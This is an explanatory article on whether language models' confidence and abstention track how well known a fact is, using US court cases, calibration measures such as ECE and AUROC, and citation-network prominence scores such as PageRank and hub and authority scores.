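# Do language models know which facts they barely know? Testing confidence against the prominence of court cases

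## What does it mean for confidence to track how well known a fact is?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text and can then answer many questions from memory. That memory is uneven because some facts appear in the training text thousands of times and others once or never, yet a model's answers can sound equally sure either way. Researchers have studied whether a model's confidence, and its willingness to say "I don't know", track how well known a fact is.

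Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote the majority opinion in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision in which the US Supreme Court held racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional. A district judge named Clifford wrote the opinion in *United States v. 24 Cases, Etc.* (1949), in which a federal trial court in Maine considered a shipment of canned herring roe. Any encyclopedia will confirm the first fact, but probably few people have had reason to write down the second again.

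The two questions have the same form, and each has one right answer. Researchers call them closed-book questions when the model must answer from memory, without documents or search. A model that names the wrong judge for the herring roe case has hallucinated, meaning it has given a definite answer that is false. The harm this does depends partly on the confidence attached to the answer. A lawyer who sees 95% next to Warren and 10% next to the Maine judge knows which name to look up, but would have no such warning if both were marked 95%.

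Brown and the herring roe case differ in prominence: how well known an item is in the world, measured without asking the model.

### The long tail

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, describes web text as roughly following a power law, in which a small share of facts occur very often and most, called the long tail, occur rarely. In the simplest power law, Zipf's law, the number of mentions is inversely proportional to rank. Suppose 100,000 court cases followed it and the most famous had 100,000 mentions. The thousandth case would have 100 mentions and the last would have one. The top thousand would have about 62% of all mentions, while each case in the bottom half would have two or fewer.

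Training a language model consists of many small corrections. The model predicts the next piece of text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that text slightly more probable. Badhe and colleagues point out that the expected adjustment toward a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. A case mentioned ten thousand times gets ten thousand corrections in much the same direction, while a case mentioned once gets a single correction, which later corrections for other text can wipe out. The model can also do well on rare facts during training by predicting something typical. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, for whom "peasant" is a safer guess than any particular life.

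A model can work out some rare facts from common ones, but not birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary because no pattern in the data leads to them. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while someone else's may appear once, in an obituary. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from training on that text to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. This reasoning comes from an estimate by Alan Turing. He found that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next thing drawn will be new. Many one-time birthdays therefore suggest that many others are missing from the text, and the model has no basis for choosing a date for those.

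Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but their analysis gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. The theory therefore covers only the rarest facts, and experiments are needed to learn what happens with facts mentioned between two and two thousand times.

Which judge wrote a court opinion is close to an arbitrary fact. The court and the year narrow the candidates, to nine justices for Brown, but no rule derives the judge's name from the case's name. Law has many little-known facts that are similarly hard to infer. Badhe and colleagues report that models that do well on bar exam questions often hallucinate about local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts and seldom-cited cases.

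### Reading a model's confidence

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. The most direct way to get it is from token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every candidate token before picking one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If "Earl" has a probability of 0.90, and "Warren" has a probability of 0.98 after "Earl", then "Earl Warren" has a probability of about 0.88.

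The model assigns that probability to a string of text and only indirectly to a fact. "Chief Justice Warren" and "Earl Warren" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them. The probability can also be very high for a false answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined errors to which two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B, had assigned a probability of at least 95%. For errors on questions about obscure entities, the correct token's median rank among the candidates was 42nd for Mistral and 16th for Qwen.

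Many companies do not reveal token probabilities, but researchers can still estimate confidence by repeated sampling. They ask the model the same question several times, with the randomness in its choice of tokens switched on, and count how often the same answer comes back. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the Stanford and Yale study of legal hallucinations, drew ten answers per question and measured confidence as the share that agreed with the answer the model gave with randomness switched off. If that answer is Warren and seven of the ten samples agree, confidence in Warren is 70%. With ten samples, confidence can only change in steps of ten percentage points, and a model that repeats the same mistake ten times gets 100%.

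Researchers can also ask the model to give a percentage with its answer, a measure called verbalized confidence. This works with any chatbot, and ordinary users can see the result. But the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of its reply, so it need not match the token probabilities behind the answer or the results of sampling. Any finding about "confidence" is therefore about one of these measures and may not hold for the others.

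### Calibration, ranking and abstention

A confidence of 70% is trustworthy if answers given with that confidence are right 70% of the time. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster, an analogy they take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. It should have rained on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other percentage.

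The usual way to put a number on it is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the distances, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |confidence_g − accuracy_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, N is the number of all answers, and the sum runs over the groups. Zero is perfect. Take a model that answers twenty questions:

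| Mean confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Distance | Weight | Weight × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 70% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.15. The overconfidence gap is a simpler measure: mean confidence minus accuracy. Mean confidence is 70% and twelve of the twenty answers (60%) are right, so the gap is 0.10. It is smaller than the ECE because the model was underconfident in the 50% group, and the gap lets that underconfidence cancel some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

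Groups of five are far too small. One lucky answer changes a group's accuracy by twenty points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error. Dahl and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups and subtracted an estimate of this bias from their results. The same problem arises whenever a researcher divides the data further, for example into famous and obscure cases.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The table has 12 × 8 = 96 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer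 has higher confidence in 38 of them and ties in 35, which gives (38 + 17.5) / 96, or about 0.58, so this model's confidence is only slightly better than chance at showing which answers to trust.

Halving every confidence would change the ECE a good deal but not the AUROC, because the order of the answers would stay the same. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) rescales confidence to lower the ECE and reports AUROC separately. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, as *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) shows in its comparison of ten ways of estimating confidence on PopQA, a set of questions with many obscure subjects. For models tuned to follow instructions, the probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.83, so the percentages were badly off but the order was good. A score computed from the model's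 internal attention values had an ECE of 0.05 but an AUROC of only 0.61. Verbalized confidence did poorly on both, with an ECE of 0.59 and an AUROC of 0.65.

Descriptions for a general audience often blur the distinction between calibration and AUROC. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), a summary of the Stanford and Yale study, explains calibration as whether confidence "is correlated with the correctness of answers", which is closer to what AUROC measures. A forecaster who gave a 99% chance of rain before every rainy day and 95% before every dry one would have a perfect AUROC but, in a dry climate, terrible calibration.

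Confidence matters most when a decision depends on it, such as whether to answer at all. Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know or is not sure. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for this choice. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, where t is a threshold stated in the instructions. With a probability p of being right, answering earns on average p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. Ordinary exam marking corresponds to a threshold of zero, where guessing never loses points.

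How much a model knows limits how many questions it can answer at a given accuracy, whatever confidence threshold it uses. If a share p of its answers is right, it can answer at most p / τ of the questions with an accuracy of τ, however well it ranks them. For example, a model that is right on 30% of obscure cases and must be right on 90% of those it answers can answer at most a third of them. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, uses this bound.

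### Two claims that are easily confused

"Confidence should track prominence" can mean that confidence should fall as cases become more obscure. It can also mean that confidence should match accuracy at every level of prominence, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time on both famous and obscure cases. This second property is called calibration within a prominence band, where a band is a group of items of similar prominence. A model can have one of these properties and lack the other.

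A model can be perfectly calibrated by the standard measure, pooled ECE, even if its confidence doesn't track how well known a fact is. For example, a model might state 60% confidence in every answer, and get 90 of 100 questions right about famous cases and 30 of 100 right about obscure ones. All 200 answers fall into a single confidence group with 60% accuracy, so the pooled ECE is zero. But the model is underconfident by 30 points on the famous cases and overconfident by 30 points on the obscure ones.

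Despite the zero, the model's confidence is a poor guide to which questions it should answer. Under the scoring rule above with a threshold of 50%, the model answers everything. It gains 80 points on the famous cases (90 right, 10 wrong) and loses 40 on the obscure ones (30 right, 70 wrong). Abstaining on the obscure cases would have doubled its total from 40 to 80. At a threshold of 75%, it answers nothing, even though it would get 90 of the 100 famous cases right.

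Now keep the accuracies at 90% and 30% and vary only the confidence:

| Confidence, famous | Confidence, obscure | Pooled ECE | ECE, famous | ECE, obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, confidence falls by 20 points as prominence decreases, while accuracy falls by 60. Checking only the direction of the change would not reveal this gap. Pooled ECE does not reliably reveal such gaps either, because it is zero both for the model with flat confidence and for the one whose confidence matches its accuracy in each band.

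If a model is calibrated within each prominence band, its mean confidence in a band equals its accuracy there, so wherever accuracy falls with prominence, confidence must fall by the same amount. But a fall in confidence alone doesn't show that the model is calibrated, because the fall may be too small. If a model were equally accurate on famous and obscure cases, its confidence should not fall at all.

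Pooling can also inflate AUROC. The middle model has a pooled AUROC of 0.81, but it gives the same confidence to every obscure case, so its AUROC within that band is 0.5. The pooled score reflects only its ability to tell famous cases from obscure ones. The bottom model has the same weakness, even though its ECE is zero in both bands. Its 30% confidence on every obscure case is well calibrated, but it does not help a lawyer with ten obscure cases decide which answers to keep. Real models' AUROC within a band varies widely. For ultra-rare diseases, *One Score, Two Decisions* found that the stated confidence of Llama-8B had an AUROC of 0.509, close to chance, while that of a model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.905.

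Flat confidence also occurs in real models. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether products that language models recommended existed in a shop's catalog. On Amazon data, the share that existed fell from 52.1% for the most popular quarter of target items to 28.2% for the least popular quarter with a Mistral model, and from 50.0% to 40.0% with a Claude model. Mean confidence hardly changed. Mistral's ECE for the least popular quarter was 0.588, which would put its mean confidence there near 87% if the errors were all toward overconfidence. Unlike the imaginary model, Mistral was probably overconfident on popular items too, though less so.

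Calibration is easy to report separately for each band, and a single pooled figure cannot show how well calibrated a model is within each one. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of abstention, calculated the ECE for the most popular and least popular thirds of its questions. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini were both better calibrated on the most popular third under every set of instructions tried.

### Why court cases suit the test

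The U.S. federal courts have three levels. The Supreme Court sits above 13 courts of appeals and 94 district courts, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Structure of the Federal Judiciary*. District courts are trial courts, where cases start and one judge presides. In the courts of appeals, most of which are called circuit courts, three or more judges review trial court decisions without a jury, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Structure of the Federal Courts*.

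Judges explain a decision in a written opinion. When several judges hear a case, the opinion that most of them join is the majority opinion. A district judge hears cases alone, so the herring roe case has an opinion but no majority opinion, and a carefully worded question about it leaves out the word "majority".

The holding is the point of law that decides the case. The government wanted to destroy 24 cases of roe only because it was tough and rubbery. The importer or packer claiming the goods objected that toughness is a matter of taste. Judge Clifford held that toughness alone can make a product unfit for food if "the average, normal person, under ordinary conditions, would not chew and swallow it".

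A precedent is an earlier decision whose holding later courts rely on. Some precedents are binding. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, once a panel of appeals judges has published an opinion, no future panel can overrule it, though the full court may reconsider the question. A district court opinion does not bind other courts, but it can persuade them. In April 1954, less than a month before Brown, the Second Circuit, which covers New York and neighboring states, ruled on a case about moldy tomato paste. In that case, *United States v. 449 Cases, Containing Tomato Paste*, Clark (1954) cited the Maine opinion to show how many things "unfit for food" can cover.

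A case citation gives an opinion's location in a reporter, a numbered series of volumes that prints court opinions. Brown is 347 U.S. 483, which means volume 347 of the U.S. Reports, starting at page 483. The herring roe case is 87 F. Supp. 826. Supreme Court opinions appear in the U.S. Reports, courts of appeals opinions in the Federal Reporter, and district court opinions in the Federal Supplement, so the citation shows the level of the court. A single volume also gives a sense of how many little-known cases there are. OpenJurist's *196 F. Supp*, the contents page for one volume of the Federal Supplement, lists 198 district court opinions, including United States v. One 1959 Chrysler Four-Door Sedan Saratoga.

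Court cases are unusually good material for testing confidence. American case law is in the public domain, and Dahl and colleagues note that language models are known to have trained on it. Separate databases record who wrote an opinion, which court issued it and how the case came out, so a researcher can check thousands of answers without reading the opinions. Even the herring roe case has such a record. The National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration of canned herring roe* lists the claimant's motion as denied and the goods as condemned to destruction. A researcher can also ask the same question about any case, famous or not, although naming one of many district judges may be harder than naming one of nine justices.

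The test also needs a measure of prominence. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot count how often Warren's name or Clifford's occurs in it. But citations in court opinions are a public record of which cases judges found worth mentioning. These citations form a network in which each opinion is a point with an arrow to every earlier opinion it cites. For example, the tomato paste case cites the herring roe case, which cites a dispute over stringy asparagus in Oregon. The number of citations a case receives is a rough measure of its prominence, and PageRank refines it by giving more weight to citations from important cases.

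## How is a case's prominence computed from citations?

A computer program can link court opinions fairly easily by their citations. When it finds "87 F. Supp. 826" in the tomato paste opinion, it looks up which opinion starts on that page and records an arrow to the herring roe case. Dahl and colleagues used eyecite, a free program of this kind, to check the citations in chatbots' answers. Judges also write shortened citations such as "id.", which means the source just mentioned. Missing these does no harm if the network records only whether one opinion cites another, because the full citation has already produced the arrow.

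The Caselaw Access Project, which put the Harvard Law School Library's collection of American court reports online, has a citation network of 6.7 million cases. *Caselaw Access Project Citation Graph* (Fitzpatrick, 2020) announced its release as a file that lists each case with the cases it cites. The text comes from scanned pages, so some citation links are bound to be wrong. If the software misreads one digit of a volume number, the link disappears or points to another case.

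Researchers also have to decide which opinions belong in the network. In *Network Analysis and the Law*, Fowler, Johnson and colleagues (2007) started with every Supreme Court majority opinion from 1791 to 2005. They used Shepard's Citations, a reference service for lawyers, to find the later majority opinions that cite each one, and did not count citations in dissents. They left out 412 opinions by single justices on matters such as extensions of time. They also dropped 2,480 unsigned decisions made without oral argument, because a change in printing practice would have made the years from 1957 to 1970 look far busier than the rest. This left 26,681 cases. Kim and Jushchuk, in a student report based on the free database CourtListener, had 33,248 cases in their Supreme Court network.

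### Citation count

The simplest measure of a case's prominence is the number of later opinions that cite it. In the network that Fowler and colleagues built, an opinion had an average of 9.1 citations from later majority opinions, with a median of 5 and a maximum of 355. *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision, had 82.

A citation count treats all citations alike. *Citation Stats* (2016), a note from Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, gives the usual objection that many citations from opinions nobody cites may mean less than a few from very popular ones.

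Suppose a court decides four cases, A, B, C and D, in that order. B cites A, C cites A and B, and D cites C. A has two citations, B and C have one each, and D has none. Eigenvector centrality takes account of which cases do the citing by making each case's score proportional to the total score of the cases that cite it. In this example, it gives every case a score of zero. No case cites D, so D scores zero. Only D cites C, so C scores zero too, and so do B and A, because every case that cites them has a score of zero. Fowler and colleagues point out the same problem in the Supreme Court network, where many cases are never cited and so add nothing to the scores of the cases they cite.

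### Hub and authority scores

Fowler and colleagues preferred a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg had developed for web search. It gives each case two scores. The authority score is high if good hubs cite the case, and the hub score is high if the case cites good authorities:

authority of a case ∝ sum of the hub scores of the cases that cite it

hub score of a case ∝ sum of the authority scores of the cases it cites

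Hub and authority scores are defined in terms of each other, so the computer starts with equal scores and updates the two sets in turn until their proportions settle. In the four-case example, with every hub score starting at 1, the authority scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 1 after one round, 5, 3 and 1 after two, and 13, 8 and 1 after three. D stays at zero. C stays at 1 while A and B grow, so its share of the total shrinks toward zero. The final scores, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, are 0.85 for A, 0.53 for B and zero for C and D.

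B and C have one citation each, but B's comes from C, which also cites A and is therefore a good hub, while C's comes from D, which cites nothing else. The method gives higher scores to cases that belong to a large cluster of opinions citing the same precedents. This probably explains why most of the twenty Supreme Court cases with the highest authority scores in 2005 concerned the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and religion, and why neither Brown nor Roe was among them. Fifty years earlier, 19 of the top twenty had involved the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between states. *Large-scale structure of time evolving citation networks* (2007) found a similar pattern in Supreme Court citations, with one set of cases staying on top for a long time before another quickly replaces it. A high authority score therefore partly reflects which areas of law the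 Court has been busy with.

The scores do contain information that a citation count lacks. Fowler and colleagues tested how well they predict which precedents courts will cite the following year. With both measures in the same statistical model, a one-standard-deviation increase in authority rank raised the chance of a Supreme Court citation by 51.4%, compared with 32.3% for citation count. In the courts of appeals, citation count was the better predictor, with an increase of 39.9% compared with 24.6% for authority rank.

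### PageRank

Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, presented Google, which ranked web pages with an algorithm called PageRank. Applied to law, it imagines a reader who opens a random case, follows one of its citations at random, does the same from there, and every so often jumps to a random case instead. A case's PageRank is the share of the time the reader spends on it:

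PR(i) = (1 − d) / N + d × Σ PR(j) / k_j

N is the number of cases, the sum runs over every case j that cites case i, and k_j is the number of cases that j cites. The damping factor d is the probability of following a citation rather than jumping. With d = 0.85 and four cases, every case starts with 0.15 / 4 = 0.0375, and the rest follows from newest to oldest:

- D = 0.0375
- C = 0.0375 + 0.85 × 0.0375 = 0.0694
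- B = 0.0375 + 0.85 × 0.0694 / 2 = 0.0670
- A = 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0670 + 0.0694 / 2) = 0.1239

C ranks above B even though each has one citation. D cites only C, so C receives everything D passes on, while C splits what it passes on between A and B. C has a higher score than D, but half of C's score is less than all of D's.

These scores add up to only 0.298, because A cites nothing and so passes on none of the score it receives. *Project 1*, a programming exercise on PageRank, explains the standard fix, in which a reader who reaches a page with no links jumps to a random page, so the page with no links shares its score equally among all pages. In the example, this has the same effect as dividing every score by 0.298.

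| Case | Cases that cite it | Citation count | Authority score | PageRank | PageRank scaled to total 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 2 | 0.85 | 0.124 | 0.416 |
| B | C | 1 | 0.53 | 0.067 | 0.225 |
| C | D | 1 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.233 |
| D | none | 0 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.126 |

All three indices rank A first. B and C tie on the count, but B has the higher authority score and C has a slightly higher PageRank.

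The analyst chooses the damping factor. At 0.85, the reader follows between five and six citations on average before jumping, if there are no dead ends along the way. *Quantifying and suppressing ranking bias in a large citation network* (2017), a study of scientific papers, uses 0.5 and calls it the usual choice for citation networks. At 0.5, the reader follows one citation on average before jumping, so distant links count for much less. The four cases keep their order, but A's share falls from 42% to 35%. In a large network, some cases with similar scores will change places.

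*Network-based ranking in social systems* (2020) notes that, as a first approximation, an item's PageRank rises in proportion to its citation count. *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion* (2026) offers some evidence that the remaining difference matters in law. It calculated PageRank for 740,887 federal cases linked by about 5.2 million citations. Judges whose opinions had a higher average PageRank were more likely to be promoted, while the total number of citations to a judge's opinions had no clear relationship with promotion. This does not show that PageRank is the better measure of a single case, because the study compared an average with a total, and a total grows with the number of opinions a judge writes.

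### Percentiles and the Caselaw Access Project's scores

Raw PageRank scores are awkward to use because they are so small. They add up to 1 across the network, so the average among 6.7 million cases is about 0.00000015. The Caselaw Access Project provides both raw scores and percentiles, which are easier to read. *Introducing CAP Case Analysis* (Fitzpatrick, 2020) announced the scores in August 2020 as a measure of a case's "all-time significance".

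The Caselaw Access Project's *Data Formats* defines the percentile as the share of cases with a lower raw score. One sample case has a raw score of 0.0000000577, well under half the average, and a percentile of 0.32. A case that no other case cites has no PageRank entry, and users should treat its score as zero, whereas the formula above gives even the uncited case D a small score.

The project describes the raw score as the probability of encountering a case by starting at a random one and following random citations. Without any jumps, nearly every reader would end up at very old cases, and in the four-case example they would all end up at A. The project therefore presumably used a damping factor, perhaps 0.85, the default in common software. The documentation does not give a damping factor or a rule for cases that cite nothing, so nobody can recompute the scores exactly from it.

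Percentiles also hide how much cases differ in citation count. In the Supreme Court network, the median case has 5 citations, the case at the 75th percentile has 11, and the most cited case has 355. A chart with percentiles on the horizontal axis squeezes the famous cases into a narrow strip at the right and spreads out thousands of cases that differ by a few citations.

A case's prominence also depends on which cases it is compared with. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) is the newest of five abortion decisions that Fowler and colleagues use as an example. Its authority score among those five is zero because the other four were decided too early to cite it, but in the full Supreme Court network it ranks above about 97% of cases. Dahl and colleagues used the Caselaw Access Project's percentiles to compare Supreme Court cases with one another. If those percentiles rank a case against all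 6.7 million cases, as the definition suggests, a Supreme Court case at the 90th percentile could still be one of the Court's more obscure decisions.

### Old cases and new ones

An opinion can cite only existing cases, so a case from last month has almost no citations, however important it is. PageRank puts new cases at a further disadvantage because a case's score also depends on how often the opinions citing it are themselves cited, and these chains of citations take decades to form. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) describes a strong bias toward old items in citation networks. *Ranking nodes in growing networks* (2015) found that a plain citation count ranked scientific papers by importance clearly better than PageRank, and advised against using PageRank for that purpose.

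One way to correct PageRank's bias toward older items is to compare each item only with others of about the same age, by subtracting their mean PageRank from the item's own and dividing by their standard deviation. Another method, CiteRank, makes the reader's random jumps land mostly on recent items, but *Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality* (2016) tested it and found that it did not remove the bias.

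Whether to correct for age depends on what the score is for. A search for the most important decisions of 2015 should compare them with others from that year. Correcting for age makes less sense when measuring how well known a case is today, because many of an old case's extra citations are real mentions that people have read. A full correction could rank the leading case from a recent year with few important decisions beside Brown v. Board of Education.

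The opposite problem is that old precedents fall out of use. Black and Spriggs (2013), in *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, studied how often federal courts cite Supreme Court decisions from the 1946 to 2004 terms (6,299 decisions, according to Lee Epstein's review on Jotwell). By the time a precedent was ten years old, its yearly citations had fallen by 65% in the Supreme Court and 72% in the courts of appeals. By twenty years, the declines were about 81% and 85%. The decline then slows. Over the next ten years, a forty-year-old precedent's yearly citations fall by 11% in the Supreme Court and 30% in the courts of appeals. Chang and Miller's *Things Fall Apart*, by contrast, found that citations in state supreme courts fall by roughly the same percentage every year.

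A case that judges cited constantly in the 1950s and then stopped citing keeps its high citation count, but its authority score can fall. *Dennis v. United States* (1951) and *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), two decisions from the Cold War campaign against communists, both lost authority from about 1973. Fowler and colleagues attribute this largely to falling hub scores among the cases that cite them. Epstein's review adds that a central position in the network slows a precedent's decline, but that this effect tends to disappear after about a decade.

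### Much cited or famous?

Judges frequently cite some cases for reasons that have little to do with fame. *Celotex Corp. v. Catrett* and *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby*, both from 1986, explain when a court may decide a lawsuit without a trial. Federal judges routinely cite them when a party asks for such a ruling, but few people outside the law have heard of either. Routine precedents can have very high citation counts. Fowler and colleagues found that the courts of appeals cited the average Supreme Court precedent 0.61 times a year, but the most for one precedent in a single year was 3,518. The same case can therefore look much more prominent in a network of all courts than in a network of Supreme Court opinions, which leaves out citations by lower courts.

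Most indices also count negative and positive citations equally. Fowler and colleagues did so deliberately, reasoning that a precedent judges criticize or distinguish still matters to current legal debate. Only about one in nine citations in their data came with a substantive interpretation of the precedent, favorable or not. Counting negative citations is right for measuring prominence, though it would be a problem for measuring approval. *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation, is famous largely because the Court later rejected it in *Brown*.

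Press coverage is a more direct sign of public fame than citations. Fowler and colleagues recorded which Supreme Court decisions since 1946 made the front page of *The New York Times*. Front-page coverage raised the chance that the Supreme Court would cite a case in a given year by 30.2%, whereas the highest possible authority rank raised it by 249.1%. In the courts of appeals and state courts, front-page coverage made no difference once the model included authority and hub ranks.

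That test is about what predicts citations, however, so it cannot show which measure better reflects what the public knows. Front-page coverage is also a crude index, because it sorts decisions into only two groups based on one day's news, and almost all district court cases would fall into the same group. A citation index can rank many more cases, but it may place Celotex above decisions that far more people could name. Researchers who have both measures can check whether their results depend on which one they use. Which index better reflects the text that language models were trained on is a separate question.

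### Using a citation network to catch invented law

A citation network can also serve as a list of existing authorities. If a chatbot cites something that no court in the network has cited, a checker flags it as a possible invention. Ovcharov (2026) tried this in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* for Ukraine, where courts cite articles of legislation rather than earlier cases. Four language models each answered 100 legal questions, and a program looked up every article they cited.

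The share of citations that looked invented depended on the size of the citation network. A companion paper, *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026), describes extracting 502 million citations from 100.7 million Ukrainian decisions, and the first version of Ovcharov's study gave these totals for the network used in its test. The corrected version states that the test used only about 467,000 citation records from roughly 33,000 decisions. Against this small network, between 15% and 21% of the models' citations looked invented. When Ovcharov checked the same answers against a network built ten weeks later from 58 million decisions, the range fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%.

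A separate register of legislation showed that the large network was right. The small network had flagged 54 different citations by a fifth system, and all 54 were real articles. The large network flagged four of the 1,108 distinct citations checked against it. Two of the four had article numbers beyond the end of the code they cited, such as article 393 of a housing code that ends at article 193. Another was a real article that no court in the data had cited, and the last may have been a repealed article.

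The false alarms occur because an article's chance of appearing in a network depends on how often courts have cited it. If a network contains a random share p of all citations, an article cited k times appears in it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, an article with 500 citations has a 99.3% chance of appearing, and one with 10 citations has a 9.6% chance. Real data collection is less random, but the formula reproduced the small network's scores to within 0.018 on average.

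The checker therefore makes most of its mistakes on obscure law. If a researcher used it to compare famous and obscure authorities, they would find more apparent hallucinations about the obscure ones even if the model had made no errors. Ovcharov expects the problem to be worse for case law, where collections have more gaps, but has not tested this. For American cases, a safer check is to look for the case itself in a collection of published opinions. The Caselaw Access Project has a record for every case in its collection, including cases no court has cited, which lack only a PageRank entry.

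## Does prominence show how often a fact appeared in training?

A public number such as a citation count can stand in for training frequency (how often a name or fact occurs in a model's training text) only if the two rise and fall together. A few developers publish their training text, so researchers can check this by counting how often names and facts occur in it.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how often facts appeared in training text. They used trivia questions with one name in the question and another in the answer, such as which city Dante was born in (Florence). Software recorded the people, places and things mentioned in each document across 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They counted a document as relevant to the Dante question if it mentioned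 both Dante and Florence.

The open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. People who were given the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder.

Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, once on a large web collection and once on the same collection after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It fell little on questions that had few, most of which the first model had already got wrong. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which probably lowered its accuracy somewhat on all questions. But the shorter training doesn't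 explain why accuracy fell more on questions that lost more documents, so the missing documents very likely caused the larger drops.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known a fact's subject was, instead of counting how often the fact appeared in training text. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and recorded the monthly page views of each question's subject. They wrote that page views were much easier to collect and matched their intuition, and that the training text of models such as GPT-3 was secret.

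GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 with the least popular subjects. The correlation between page views and answering correctly was about 0.4 for the largest model and 0.1 for one of the smallest. Questions about which country something is in showed no trend, probably because the country can often be guessed from the name.

PopQA made page views a standard measure of prominence. Its results don't show how well page views approximate training frequency, because a model can do better on popular subjects even if the two are only weakly correlated.

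### Page views against the training text

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared prominence directly with frequency in training text. They used OLMo 3, a family of models whose training text is public, and indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of it. They drew 5,000 random entities from Wikidata for each of five types: people, places, organizations, works of art and products. They counted how often each entity's name and unambiguous aliases occurred in the training text, and compared the counts with Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024.

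They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also repeatedly asked the models which of two entities was more popular, and turned the answers into a ranking. The averages over the five types were:

| Entities | Page views and training frequency | Judgments of the 32-billion-parameter model and training frequency |
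|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 in the sample | 0.755 | 0.795 |
| The 200 most frequent of each type | 0.408 | 0.509 |
| The 200 least frequent of each type | 0.101 | 0.308 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that page views agree strongly with training frequency overall but become unreliable for rare entities. Their sampling affects both conclusions. To limit the number of pairwise questions, they kept only the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent entities of each type and dropped the 4,600 in between, or 92% of each type.

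Suppose page views could tell the frequent entities from the rare ones perfectly, but put each group in random order. The rank correlation would still be 0.75. To see why, put the ranks on a scale from 0 to 1, where they have a variance of 1/12. The two groups have average ranks of 1/4 and 3/4, and this difference alone accounts for a variance of 1/16, or three quarters of the total. Order within the groups can only affect the remaining quarter:

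overall correlation = 0.75 + 0.25 × average correlation within the two groups

This holds whenever the groups don't overlap in page views. For people, the correlations within the groups were 0.003 and 0.557, so the formula gives 0.82, which is what Mozafari and colleagues found. For products it gives 0.83 but they found 0.69, so some rare products must have had more page views than some frequent ones. The overall figure of 0.755 therefore mostly shows that page views can separate the top 4% from the bottom 4%, and it gives almost no information about the middle.

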